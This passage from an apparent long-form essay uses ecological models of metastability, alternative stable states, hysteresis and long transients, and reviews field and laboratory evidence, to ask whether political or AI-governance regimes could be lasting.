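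The physicists in that experiment could measure the landscape, which nobody can do for a civilisation. Since Δ*U* and *s* both appear inside the exponential, a modest error in either could change the estimated lifetime by orders of magnitude. The formula is more useful as evidence that very long lifetimes can arise from ordinary conditions than for calculating the lifetime of a particular political order.

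### A test for metastability

Lebowitz and Penrose described a system in a metastable state as one that is in a single phase, takes a long time to leave the state and rarely returns after leaving. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (Bianchi and Gaudillière, 2011) gives the example of freezing fog. Its droplets stay liquid until they hit the ground or a tree, then freeze into rime, and typically stay frozen until the temperature or pressure changes. To make "a long time" precise, the paper compares the time a system takes to settle within the state with the mean time it takes to leave. If settling is much faster, how the system entered the state stops affecting its behavior well before it leaves.

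This gives a usable test for any regime. The regime should settle quickly after a disturbance, last far longer than it takes to settle, and have an expected lifetime that hardly depends on how it began. The test does not depend on whether the system ever returns to the regime after leaving it, since a ball can pass back and forth between two equally deep valleys and still spend a very long time in each.

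The logistic population with *R* = 1.5 and *N* = 100 qualifies as metastable. It recovers from small disturbances in about two average lifetimes and survives for about 2,000. Its starting size matters only if it is very small. With a high ceiling, the chance of dying out early is two thirds for a single founder but under 2 per cent for ten founders, and populations that survive this early stage have similar prospects.

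Chazottes, Collet and Méléard (2014), in *Sharp asymptotics for the quasi-stationary distribution of birth-and-death processes*, proved the separation of timescales for a broad class of such models. A population of scale *K* approaches its quasi-stationary distribution within a time of order *K* log *K* at most, while extinction takes a time exponential in *K*. Chazottes (2017), in *On time scales and quasi-stationary distributions for multitype birth-and-death processes*, found a similar separation for populations of several interacting types.

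There is less laboratory evidence. Drake and Griffen (2013) remark in *Experimental demonstration of accelerated extinction in source-sink metapopulations* that ecologists have rarely tested extinction theory in controlled experiments. In their own experiment with water fleas, they put five animals in each chamber because earlier work had shown that five were enough to remove the effect of starting population size.

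Some processes fail the test for a metastable regime because they end before they settle into any typical condition. Méléard and Villemonais simulated a population that wanders at random below a fixed ceiling and can vanish at any moment in a catastrophe. It settles toward its quasi-stationary distribution at a rate of 0.098 per unit of time. Nearly all populations survive long enough to come close to that distribution when the catastrophe rate is 0.001, but only about three in ten million do when it is 0.5.

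People can observe how quickly a civilisation's order recovers from disturbances, but they cannot observe many complete lifetimes, so near misses are a partial substitute. Collet, Martínez and Méléard (2026), in *Threatening excursions in large population quasi-stationary birth and death systems*, show that a population makes many large excursions from its balance point before the one that ends in extinction. Excursions beyond a given distance occur at random times but at a steady average rate, which falls exponentially with distance. The population returns to its usual range after nearly all of them. A recent near miss in a settled regime therefore does not mean that the end is closer, but frequent large excursions do suggest that the regime is weak.

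### Whether the exit rate can fall fast enough

Even linear growth in the logistic model's ceiling, *N*, would give the population a chance of surviving for ever. That chance exists only if the risks over time add up to a finite total, and they do here because the exit rate falls exponentially with *N*. If *N* starts at 100 and rises by one every average lifetime, the chance that the population ever dies out is below 1 per cent.

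Shared fluctuations make permanence harder. With *c* = 1, as in the table above, linear growth reduces the risk only in proportion to 1/*t*, so extinction remains certain, though it may take an extremely long time. With *c* = 3, linear growth would be enough to avoid certain extinction. No amount of growth is enough if the rate of total catastrophe is constant.

In the landscape picture, the ratio 2Δ*U*/*s*² has to rise only slightly faster than the logarithm of time, but it must keep rising for ever.

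These results limit the argument that civilisation must eventually leave every condition between extinction and lasting security. The argument holds for an intermediate regime that stops growing and improving its defences, or one that faces a shared danger it cannot remove. Bostrom's surveillance state could be an exception only if no such danger remained and its control kept tightening. Endless tightening is hard to reconcile with a technological standstill, though a state might keep improving its organisation for a very long time without new inventions.

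### Lifetimes and horizons

Whether permanence matters in practice depends on how far ahead one looks. If a settled regime has mean lifetime *T*, the chance that it is still in place after a time *H* is e^(−*H*/*T*). For a mean lifetime of a million years:

| Horizon | Chance that the regime is still in place |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 99% |
| 100,000 years | 90% |
| 10 million years | 0.005% |

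Making this regime truly absorbing would raise its chance of lasting 10,000 years by only one percentage point. It would raise the chance of lasting 100,000 years, the period Bostrom used in defining extinction, by only ten points. Over cosmic timescales the increase is almost 100 points, which is why the distinction matters so much to people who give heavy weight to the very distant future.

The people who live under a regime have a more immediate reason to care how long it lasts. A tyranny that lasted a million years would rule some 40,000 generations, and its eventual fall would help almost none of them.

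## Multiple equilibria and the cost of going back

The populations in the last section could settle at only one level above zero. In many other ecological models, the same outside conditions allow two or more levels, and the system's history determines which one it occupies. Ecologists call these levels alternative stable states. Returning to an old state can take far more effort than leaving it did, even when returning is possible.

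### From Lewontin to May

Richard Lewontin explained in 1969 how a community of species could have more than one stable state. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) quote his reasoning in *Alternative stable states in ecology*. If the equations for the community are linear, only one stable mixture can contain every species. If they are nonlinear, "there may be multiple stable points with all species present". There may also be stable mixtures that lack some species. For example, when each of two competing species harms the other more than itself, one drives the other out, and their starting numbers determine which.

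In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) separated two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, with faster return meaning greater stability. He defined resilience as the system's capacity to absorb disturbance and still keep the same relationships among its parts.

A system can be stable without being very resilient, and vice versa. In Lake Michigan, the annual catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s. Holling thought that fishing had been reducing the population's resilience all along, until a small extra loss to an invading predator, the sea lamprey, was enough to make it collapse. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips fir trees in eastern Canada,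 is the opposite case. Its numbers swing enormously, yet the insect and its forest have persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s.

Other ecologists later used "resilience" to mean the speed of return to equilibrium, and Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, warn that the two definitions conflict. The word has Holling's meaning here.

In 1977 Robert May reviewed how several stable states arise in simple models of grazing land, insect pests and human parasites. In Lewontin's approach, the landscape is fixed and the question is how hard a push the ball needs to reach another valley. Beisner and colleagues associate May with a shift of emphasis to how a changing environment reshapes the valleys.

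### A worked model

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, wrote a model of the budworm that shows both approaches at work. In scaled units it is:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*q*) − *x*²/(1 + *x*²)

Here *x* is the density of budworm, *r* its growth rate when rare, and *q* the density that the food supply could support. The last term is the loss to birds and other predators. Birds mostly ignore a rare caterpillar but learn to search for a common one, so losses at first rise with the square of density. Losses then level off because birds can eat only so much.

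Apart from zero, the equilibria are the densities at which growth per insect equals loss per insect:

*r*(1 − *x*/*q*) = *x*/(1 + *x*²)

The left side is a straight line that falls as food runs short. The right side rises to a peak at *x* = 1 and then falls, because once the birds are nearly full, each extra caterpillar lowers the others' risk of being eaten. This lower risk makes a second regime possible.

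With *q* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the equation becomes *x*³ − 10*x*² + 21*x* − 10 = 0, which factorises as (*x* − 2)(*x*² − 8*x* + 5) = 0. The solutions are about 0.68, 2 and 7.32. The population grows below 0.68, shrinks between 0.68 and 2, grows between 2 and 7.32, and shrinks above 7.32. The equilibria at 0.68 and 7.32 are therefore stable, and 2 is the threshold between their basins. Predators hold the population down in the low regime, and food limits it in the high one.

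Holling's distinction matters here because recovery speed alone would make the two regimes look about equally secure. After a small disturbance, the gap from equilibrium closes at a rate of about 0.20 per unit of time in the low regime and 0.24 in the high one. But an increase of just over 1.3 ends the low regime, while the high one can absorb a loss of up to 5.3. In the landscape for this equation, the ridge is only about 0.05 above the low valley floor and 1.0 above the high one, so random shocks of equal strength would usually end the low regime much sooner.

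### Up and back down

Suppose *r* rises slowly enough for the population to keep up with it, and then falls again, while *q* stays at 10.

| *r* | Population while *r* rises | Threshold | Population while *r* falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.39 | none | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 3.69 | 5.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.00 | 7.32 |
| 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 7.67 |
| 0.60 | 7.93 | none | 7.93 |

As *r* rises, the low equilibrium and the threshold move closer together. When *r* reaches about 0.560, they meet at a density of 1.14, the low regime disappears, and the population jumps to 7.72. If *r* then falls, the population stays high well below 0.560. When *r* reaches about 0.384, the high equilibrium meets the threshold at a density of 4.78, and the population drops to 0.44.

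The jumps occur at two critical values of *r*, where the line for growth just touches the curve for predation. Their heights and slopes are equal there, so *r* = 2*x*³/(1 + *x*²)² and *q* = 2*x*³/(*x*² − 1). For *q* = 10, the second equation becomes *x*³ − 5*x*² + 5 = 0, whose positive roots are 1.138 and 4.781. Substituting these into the first equation gives critical values of 0.560 and 0.384. Two stable positive states exist only when *r* is between these values.

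The gap between them is hysteresis. Undoing the shift requires pushing conditions back past the point where it happened. A forester who responded to the outbreak by lowering *r* back to 0.55 would see the population fall only from 7.72 to 7.67. To end the outbreak by lowering *r*, the forester would have to cut it to 31 per cent below the value at which the outbreak began.

Instead of lowering *r*, the forester can kill insects directly. At *r* = 0.5, killing just over 73 per cent of them pushes the population below the threshold, and predators then bring it the rest of the way down. If the forester first lowers *r* to 0.4, killing 37 per cent is enough. The effort needed to go back therefore depends on the method, and combining moderate efforts of both kinds may succeed where either alone would fail.

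### Four properties that people confuse

A system can have a steep response, meaning a large change caused by a small change in conditions, without having a second regime. In the budworm model, two stable positive states are possible only if *q* is above 3√3, or about 5.2. If *q* is 5, raising *r* from 0.6 to 0.7 triples the population density from 0.87 to 2.62, and lowering *r* again takes it back through the same densities.

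At a threshold, the system's long-run behaviour changes in kind as well as amount. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) uses "threshold" for the boundary between two basins, such as the density of 2 above, and "tipping point" for a critical value of an outside condition, such as *r* = 0.560. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

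Infectious disease has a threshold of the broader kind but no hysteresis. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, give the example of an infection that people can catch repeatedly, which follows the logistic model from the last section. The disease persists if each case would cause more than one other, on average, in a fully susceptible population, and otherwise dies out. Just above that threshold few people are infected, about 9 per cent when the figure is 1.1. Bringing the figure back below one is enough to eliminate the disease.

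Hysteresis makes a return harder, but how much harder varies. With *q* = 100 instead of 10, the upward jump comes at *r* = 0.505 and the downward one at 0.040, so reversal takes a 92 per cent cut in *r*. Foresters may have no way to cut *r* that far, but a large enough cut would still reverse the jump. Removing the original pressure may also fail to reverse a shift. Holling gives an example from the rangelands of the western United States, where a 17-year experiment found that removing the cattle did not bring back the grass once shrubs and trees had grown large and dense enough to take most of the water. He concluded that people would have to clear the shrubs and trees. Rocha and colleagues criticise the habit of classing regime shifts as reversible if they lack hysteresis and irreversible if they have it.

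Irreversibility means that no available change in conditions restores the earlier regime. Extinction is the clearest case, and a system can reach it smoothly. *Stability of Grazing Systems* (Noy-Meir, 1975) models a pasture whose plants grow at a rate that depends on how much vegetation is left. If how much each animal eats does not level off at low and moderate plant densities, the vegetation declines continuously as the herd grows, until it vanishes at some herd size. Removing every animal then does not restore the pasture, because no plants are left to regrow.

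That result changes if the plants have roots, bulbs or shoots that the animals cannot reach. Heavy grazing then leads to a sparse but steady pasture instead of bare ground, and removing the animals lets the vegetation recover. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what survives it, not on how suddenly it happened.

Extinction also shows that an absorbing state need not be an attractor. In the budworm equation, a very small population grows, so it moves away from zero. Extinction becomes an attractor only if populations below some size tend to shrink, for example because animals cannot find mates. Bostrom's minimum viable population is such a threshold.

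### Slow variables and the landscape

Calling *r* an outside condition was a simplification, because the budworm eventually changes it. Ludwig, Jones and Holling separated fast variables from slow ones. Budworm numbers can rise several hundredfold in a few years, whereas trees take seven to ten years to replace their foliage and can live for more than a century. Over a few seasons, the forest is effectively fixed while the budworm population changes.

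In the model, the landscape changes over decades because *r* is proportional to the total branch area of the forest, while *q* stays constant. A young forest has few branches, so birds search it thoroughly and *r* is low. As the trees grow, *r* rises above the upper critical value and an outbreak begins. The insects then kill trees, which lowers *r* until it falls below the lower critical value and the outbreak collapses. The forest regrows and the cycle repeats.

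Both regimes are stable while the forest stays fixed, but neither is permanent once the forest can respond. The lasting pattern is the cycle between them, which hysteresis helps drive rather than trapping the system in one regime. Rocha and colleagues point out that the mathematics always allowed a regime to be a single resting point, a cycle, or even bounded chaotic movement.

Intervention can add a further regime. In New Brunswick, insecticide spraying stopped the budworm cycle, but it also kept enough trees alive to go on feeding the insects. Ludwig, Jones and Holling call the result a "perpetual outbreak", in which insects are plentiful and the forest is fairly intact.

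AI capability may play the same role in politics as the forest. Two rival powers might deter each other in a stable balance at one level of capability that might disappear at a higher level, even if neither side's aims had changed. We therefore learn little about how long the balance will last from an argument that it is stable today, unless the argument also covers what happens as capability grows.

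### Why there need not be two

Textbooks often use landscapes with two valleys because they are the simplest ones that show a shift. More variables often allow more stable states. Suppose ten species compete, and each harms every rival more than it harms itself. In the simplest model with equal growth rates and equal food limits, any one of the ten can keep out small numbers of the others, so the same conditions allow ten stable outcomes.

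Krueger and colleagues describe a system that may have three stable states. At intermediate rainfall in the tropics and subtropics, forest, savannah and grassland can all occur under the same climate. Grass fuels fires that kill young trees, while a closed canopy shades out the grass and suppresses fire. Ecologists still dispute how far this evidence establishes separate stable states, but the theory does not limit the number to two. For civilisation, the number would depend on which feedbacks exist, so nobody can infer it from the picture of a landscape.

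### What an AI outcome would have to satisfy

Anyone who claims that an AI outcome is an alternative stable state needs to name the variables that define it, identify a feedback that restores them after a disturbance, and show that a different regime could last under the same outside conditions.

For a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs, the variables might be the size of the largest run and the number of states that comply. The feedback would be inspections and penalties that bring a violator back into line before others copy it. The last condition requires that an unrestrained race could also sustain itself with the same chips, inspection technology and rivalries, perhaps because each state races only while the others do. If all this holds, the treaty might be hard to reach from a race but fairly secure once in force. If compliance instead rises and falls smoothly with the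 cost of inspection, there is only one regime, which shifts as conditions change.

As with claims of permanence, the answer depends on the variables chosen to describe the outcome. "Superintelligence" specifies the level of one variable but not a feedback that would keep a society secure.

Modelers also partly choose what counts as an outside condition. In Beisner and colleagues' fishing example, the catch is an outside condition if boats take the same amount however many fish remain, but fishing belongs inside the model as a variable if crews respond quickly to the size of the stock. In the treaty example, AI capability is an outside condition only if it hardly responds to whether states are racing. Otherwise capability would soon differ between the treaty and race regimes, and comparing them at the same capability level would be misleading.

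A state's persistence is not enough evidence either, because outside conditions may simply have stayed the same. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) regard field observations as hints of alternative stable states and consider experiments and models essential for a good diagnosis. In the basic experiment, researchers push the system into a new state, stop pushing and see whether it stays there. The nearest political equivalent would be to check whether an order survives once the war, emergency powers or dominant leader that created it is gone.

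## What field and laboratory evidence says about regime shifts

Ecologists have argued since the 1980s about how long a new state must last after the disturbance ends before it counts as a second regime. In 1983 Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa examined the published examples and found none convincing. Some compared places with different physical conditions. In others, the difference lasted only while people kept disturbing one of the sites, or nobody had watched long enough to know whether it would last.

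### What counts as proof

Three requirements came out of that debate. Both states must occur under the same outside conditions. Which one the system settles into must depend on where it started. Each state must also last for at least one complete turnover, the time it takes for every organism present at the start to die and be replaced.

The turnover rule guards against mistaking a few old survivors for a regime. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) discusses Robert Paine's experiments on rocky shores, where removing a predator let its prey grow too large for it to eat. These large prey survived after the predator came back, which looked like a second regime. But no young prey could grow up to replace them, so the difference would have ended when they died.

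Field observations alone rarely meet these requirements. Sudden jumps in a time series and sharp boundaries between two kinds of vegetation are consistent with the theory, but also with a steep response within a single regime or with a slow cycle. Ecologists often cited abrupt changes in the North Pacific as regime shifts until longer records suggested that they were part of a regular oscillation. Finding a reinforcing feedback isn't sufficient evidence either, because other feedbacks may outweigh it.

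Schröder and colleagues therefore looked only for controlled experiments and found 35. They accepted four designs, which correspond to different ways of exploring the budworm model from the last section.

| Design | Two regimes | One regime | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an outside condition, then lower it again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disturb the system and see whether it recovers | 3 | 5 | 7 |
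| Start copies from different mixtures | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Treat copies identically and see whether they diverge | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 14 |

Most of the inconclusive experiments stopped too soon. Of the 21 conclusive ones, 13 (62 per cent) found two regimes, though six of those 13 had minor flaws. Only one conclusive experiment, on baker's yeast, tested directly for hysteresis by raising a condition and then lowering it again.

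Experiments found two regimes more often in the laboratory (ten of 12 conclusive experiments) than in the field (three of nine). If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Schröder and colleagues suggest several explanations. Laboratories mostly use small, short-lived organisms, and field experiments are harder to do well. Laboratories also exclude the weather, and a system that is disturbed more than once per turnover may never settle into any regime. That last explanation would limit how far the theory applies outdoors, whereas the difficulty of fieldwork would only make two regimes harder to demonstrate there.

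More complicated communities were no more likely to have several regimes. One experiment with seven species found a single outcome, while two others found several outcomes with only three species each.

### Yeast and other positive cases

The cleanest demonstration also used yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside the cell, so neighbours share the product, and cells in a moderately dense culture grow about 40 per cent faster than cells in a sparse one. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium every day and discarded the rest, which let them set the death rate exactly. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they kept one cell in 750.

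Every culture survived at a dilution factor of 250. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures settled at a steady level if they started above a critical density and died out if they started below it. Some cultures that started close to the critical density survived while others died under identical treatment. All cultures collapsed at higher factors. As the dilution factor rose, the steady level fell and the critical density rose until the two met, as the low equilibrium and the threshold do in the budworm model.

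This easily satisfies the turnover rule. A culture that holds steady at a dilution factor of 750 has to double more than nine times a day, so six days cover over fifty generations. The team also tested resilience by adding salt for one day. Cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones went extinct, even though they had been just as steady before the salt was added.

One of the two regimes in this experiment is extinction, so the result shows that a living population can be stable alongside an absorbing state, but not that two living regimes can exist under the same conditions. The tipping point was also hard to locate. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, a later experiment with the same kind of system, yeast held steady at a factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. The researchers needed a fitted model to place the tipping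 point at about 1,505, because noise and slow recovery make measurements least reliable close to it.

Jeff Gore, who led the 2012 work, told MIT News that the same model is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but that "it's very hard to prove that this is happening".

Some outdoor studies support the existence of alternative regimes, though their evidence is narrower. Arctic salt marshes can stay bare after heavy grazing by geese, probably because plants maintain the soil conditions they need to grow. In an experiment on pond food webs, the initial ratio of predators to prey determined the final community only at intermediate productivity, so an experiment limited to rich or poor ponds would have found a single regime.

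Rocha and colleagues list kelp forests among the well-documented regime shifts. Sea urchins can graze a forest down to bare rock and then keep it bare. But none of the three conclusive marine experiments in the 2005 review found two regimes, so no conclusive experiment supported the case for kelp at that date. Rocha and colleagues also give rainfall thresholds from observational studies. Forest gives way to savannah when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savannah turns into forest only when it rises to about 2,000. That gap looks like hysteresis on the scale of a continent, but the studies did not manipulate rainfall, so soil and the history of fire could account for some of it.

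### Shallow lakes

Shallow lakes have long been the standard example in the field. Plants on the lake bed keep the water clear by holding down sediment and suppressing algae, while dense algae block the light that plants need. The theory predicts that a lake with a middle level of nutrients, roughly 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, will be either clear and full of plants or turbid and full of algae.

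The most striking support came from removing fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The water often cleared dramatically. Supporters of the theory warned at the time that the real test was whether it stayed clear. Later monitoring showed that lakes tended to become turbid again within five to ten years unless people also reduced the nutrients.

*Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) describes a much larger test by Thomas Davidson and colleagues. They collected 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America, and compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae in the water. A single summer is too noisy to show whether there are two regimes, so they averaged over longer periods. If lakes have two lasting regimes, the averaged points should still form two separate groups, and a single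 line should fit them no better than before. The points should move closer to the line if there is only one regime.

With five-year averages, nutrients explained over 80 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, and there was no sign of two clusters.

The strength of this result depends on whether the method would have detected a second regime. The team tested it on simulated lakes with two regimes, and it found them. But in the main simulation either regime could occur at any nutrient level, and at a typical nitrogen concentration the turbid one had about four times as much chlorophyll. The theory predicts two regimes only at intermediate nutrient levels, and the difference in chlorophyll might be smaller. Only 99 lakes had enough data for five-year averages. Restricting the analysis to intermediate nutrient levels left 27 and made the conclusions less certain. In another simulation, a second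 state that appeared occasionally and didn't last gave nearly the same results as no second state. The study is therefore strong evidence against large, lasting differences across most lakes, and weaker evidence against small or brief ones.

Daniel Graeber, one of Davidson's co-authors, limited the claim to temperate lakes. He also concluded that adding predatory fish cannot keep a lake clear in the long run and that only a sustained cut in nutrients can.

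Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015), in *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, appraised 135 reports and found that very few met the criteria for a true regime shift. In their 2026 review, Krueger and colleagues cite the finding of a straight-line relationship but still place shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for two stable states. They suggest that whether a lake has two stable states varies with its depth, its water circulation and how uneven it is. Some lakes switch regularly between two recognisable conditions, neither of which is a lasting regime, because the plants that clear the water also help nutrients build up until the sediment releases phosphorus and the plants decline.

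### Thousands of field studies

The broadest negative evidence comes from Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They assembled 4,601 measurements, all from field experiments or field observations, of how ecosystems responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and the loss of species. Each measurement was a log response ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a quantity under pressure to the same quantity without it. If fertiliser doubled plant biomass, for example, the log response ratio would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

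The data fell into 36 sets, and the team applied three tests to each. The first was whether responses changed at all as the pressure grew, and in 23 sets they did. The second was whether the spread of responses jumped, as it should if some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. The spread changed significantly in eight sets, but in three of them it did so only at the most extreme pressure, and in two it shrank. The other three were consistent with a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbial respiration. The third test was whether responses formed two separate clusters, and they did not in any of the 36 sets.

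Such tests can miss a real threshold. Suppose every lake in a region collapses suddenly, but at different pollution levels spread evenly over the range. The average condition then declines in a straight line, although no individual lake declines gradually. Without noise, the data would still form two clusters, but enough noise merges them. If two regimes are equally common and the noise is normally distributed, the combined distribution has two peaks only if the regimes are more than two standard deviations apart. A threshold that halves biomass shifts the log ratio by 0.69, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 is enough to hide it.

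The actual noise was much larger. In the pooled data, responses to even the weakest pressures included changes of more than fivefold. If that spread were normal noise around no effect, it could hide two regimes that differed by a factor of five.

Hillebrand and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their own simulations, the test for two clusters lost nearly all its power at moderate noise levels. The less power a test has, the less a negative result should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks a dataset is as likely as not to contain a threshold, and the test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A negative result lowers the probability of a threshold from 50 to 10 per cent if the test detects nine in ten real thresholds, but only to 46 per cent if it detects one in five.

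Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) made these points in a published reply. They added that a threshold may move over time, and that researchers may miss it by measuring at the wrong scale. They concluded that the findings do not weaken the evidence from individual ecosystems, but agreed that it is hard to predict where a particular threshold lies. They also argued that knowing a threshold may exist can make people more careful, even if nobody knows where it is.

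The experiments may also have been too short to show thresholds, since few lasted more than tens of generations. *Special feature: measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* (2021) responds to Hillebrand and colleagues with sediment records that show ecosystems reorganising repeatedly over long periods as outside conditions changed. But this pattern is also compatible with a single regime that tracks those conditions. Hillebrand and colleagues saw no strong reason why threshold crossings should become more common with time. They also objected that if critics can always blame a missing threshold on too short a study, no evidence could ever count against thresholds.

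Some ecosystems have thresholds, but nobody has shown that they are the usual response to pressure. Pooled field data also cannot show that they are rare.

### Different meanings of "tipping point"

Some of the disagreement is about how terms are defined. Krueger and colleagues note that one influential definition of "tipping point" allows the change to be gradual, while another requires a feedback, a threshold and persistence. In physics, a "critical" transition is usually continuous, whereas ecologists use the word for a sudden jump. Rocha and colleagues write that coral scientists expect a shift to last at least five years, while oceanographers expect it to last decades.

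These differences affect how common tipping points appear to be. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* (2024) states that threshold responses to disturbance are common, meaning that some ecosystems absorb a great deal of damage before their functioning declines in proportion. A forest that loses many trees but little growth meets this definition, even if it has no second regime. Similarly, Rocha and colleagues count low oxygen in coastal water as a regime shift with a known tipping point, because many fish die when oxygen falls below two millilitres per litre. That limit on what fish can tolerate doesn't by itself show that the water would stay low in oxygen if people removed the cause.

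Krueger and colleagues compare eleven cases, from magnets to energy systems, and use them to develop questions about any supposed tipping point, namely whether it exists, whether people can measure it, whether they can steer it, and for whom. The yeast cultures do well on the first three questions because researchers mapped the threshold and could move a culture across it. The answers are less clear for the Amazon. Scientists understand the feedback by which the forest recycles its own rain, but they have limited evidence of a single tipping point for the whole forest and have directly observed tipping only in particular areas. Across the paper's ecological and climate examples, confidence in the mechanisms remains steady as the systems get larger, but confidence about whether thresholds exist and where they lie declines.

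Racial segregation in American cities, where the term "tipping point" originated, is the closest of their cases to politics. The idea was that white residents would leave a neighbourhood once the share of black residents passed a certain level. Early studies found no universal or predictable level. Later ones found tipping points that differed between cities and were associated with white residents' racial attitudes. Between 1970 and 2010, tipping became less closely linked to those attitudes and more closely to the availability of housing elsewhere. The question "for whom" also matters here, because some cities used housing rules to keep minorities below the supposed threshold.

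### What carries over to a civilisation building AI

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, which Krueger and colleagues discuss, applies to any group whose members wait for one another to act. For example, 100 states might be deciding whether to join a treaty that limits AI training. One state will join unconditionally, one will join once another has, one will join once two others have, and so on up to the last, which waits for the other 99. All 100 end up joining. If the state that needed one other member needs two instead, only the unconditional state joins, because every other state now needs at least two members. This change raises the average requirement by only one hundredth of a state, but it cuts membership from 100 to one.

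If governments follow the rule, this result is as certain for them as for any other group that does. But it is hard to find out whether they follow it and what their thresholds are, and a tiny error could reverse the prediction.

The 13 positive results in 21 conclusive experiments don't imply a 62 per cent chance that civilisation has several regimes, because ecologists did not choose the ecosystems at random, let alone from a population that includes civilisations. Dai and colleagues measured fluctuations in at least 46 copies of each culture, but there is only one civilisation to observe, and nobody can run the arrival of advanced AI twice from different starting points. Natural comparisons help only a little. North and South Korea developed very differently after their division, but outside powers kept supporting each side, which is one of the faults that Connell and Sousa found in the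 early ecological examples.

The causes of regime shifts can also change over time. Researchers studying segregation had many cities to compare, but the causes of tipping still changed within forty years. AI could change how people work, fight and govern much faster than that. It could also create institutions that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an ecologist can list every species in a bottle before an experiment begins. Rocha and colleagues observe that the classic theory of regime shifts does not deal well with evolution and novelty, and that building models whose agents develop behaviour nobody programmed in advance remains an open problem. If new states keep becoming possible, a list of today's regimes may leave out the most important one.

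Even the turnover rule is hard to apply here. The present order among nuclear-armed states dates from 1945, so it has lasted about one human lifetime, barely one full turnover of people. A government run by AI systems that never age or retire might never complete one. It would then survive as Paine's oversized prey did, because the same individuals stayed alive and not because others would have replaced them.

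The ecological record is still relevant to AI because it also shows how well experts recognise regimes. Researchers studying real organisms, who had often identified a plausible feedback, expected two regimes in many systems where later work found only one or was inconclusive. Six of the nine conclusive field experiments found only one regime. Few of the 135 freshwater reports met the criteria, and the field's best example is now disputed. Claims about AI outcomes rest on much less evidence, and usually on an analogy with a landscape that nobody has measured.

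Noise may have hidden some of the missing regimes, which is a reason to keep looking for a second regime but not to be confident that one exists. The same caution applies to the idea that AI must tip the world into one of two basins, and to the hope that a treaty or a balance of power would sustain itself once established.

In the same record, Hillebrand and colleagues found that even weak pressures sometimes produced very large responses, and they could detect no threshold at which the danger began. This evidence doesn't support expecting AI to change society only mildly.

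## Long transients: stability that was never an equilibrium

A population can satisfy the turnover rule many times over without being at an equilibrium. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) reviews models and field records in which a system held steady or cycled regularly, sometimes for hundreds of generations, and then changed abruptly although outside conditions had stayed the same. The paper calls the period before the change a long transient. During it, the system looks settled but is still moving towards another state, too slowly for anyone to notice.

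Their definition requires the apparent regime to last a long time without being truly stable, and to end in a change much quicker than the regime itself. In *Long transients in ecology*, Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020) also include systems that drift very slowly throughout. They make "long" more precise by requiring that some parameter of the system could be set to make the transient last as long as one likes.

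Someone investigating the collapse of a fishery usually looks for something that changed shortly beforehand. But if the fishery was in a long transient, the trigger may be decades old, or there may be none. Extinction debt is a well-known case with an old trigger. After people clear part of a habitat, some of the remaining species can no longer persist there, but they may take 20 to 100 generations or more to disappear.

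### Passing a ghost

The budworm model contains one kind of long transient. As the insects' growth rate *r* rises, the valley that holds the population at low density disappears at *r* = 0.5595. Just above that value, the landscape is still almost flat where the valley was, so the population grows slowly through the densities where it used to settle. If *r* stops rising at 0.561, the passage takes roughly 190 time units. At *r* = 0.5, the population recovered from small disturbances in about five. Mathematicians call the remains of the vanished equilibrium a *ghost attractor*.

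Near any vanishing point of this type, the motion reduces to a simple equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *e* + *x*²

Here *x* is the position relative to the point where the equilibrium vanished, and *e* measures how far conditions have gone past the critical value. If *e* is negative, there is a valley at −√|*e*| and a ridge at √|*e*|. If *e* is positive, there is neither, and *x* always increases. Integrating the time d*x*/(*e* + *x*²) over all *x* gives a passage time of π/√*e*, which is about 31 time units for *e* = 0.01 and 314 for *e* = 0.0001.

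The system spends nearly all of this time in a short stretch. With *e* = 0.0001, it takes 312 units of time to move from −1 to 1, and 294 of those are spent between −0.1 and 0.1. It then moves from 0.1 to 1 in nine units.

Hastings and colleagues give a field example from about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands. During a period of low water, plants spread and the water became clear. When the water rose again, some lakes turned turbid at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years. They interpret the clear state as a ghost, which would fit the later finding that shallow lakes show no sign of two lasting regimes when researchers average the data over five years.

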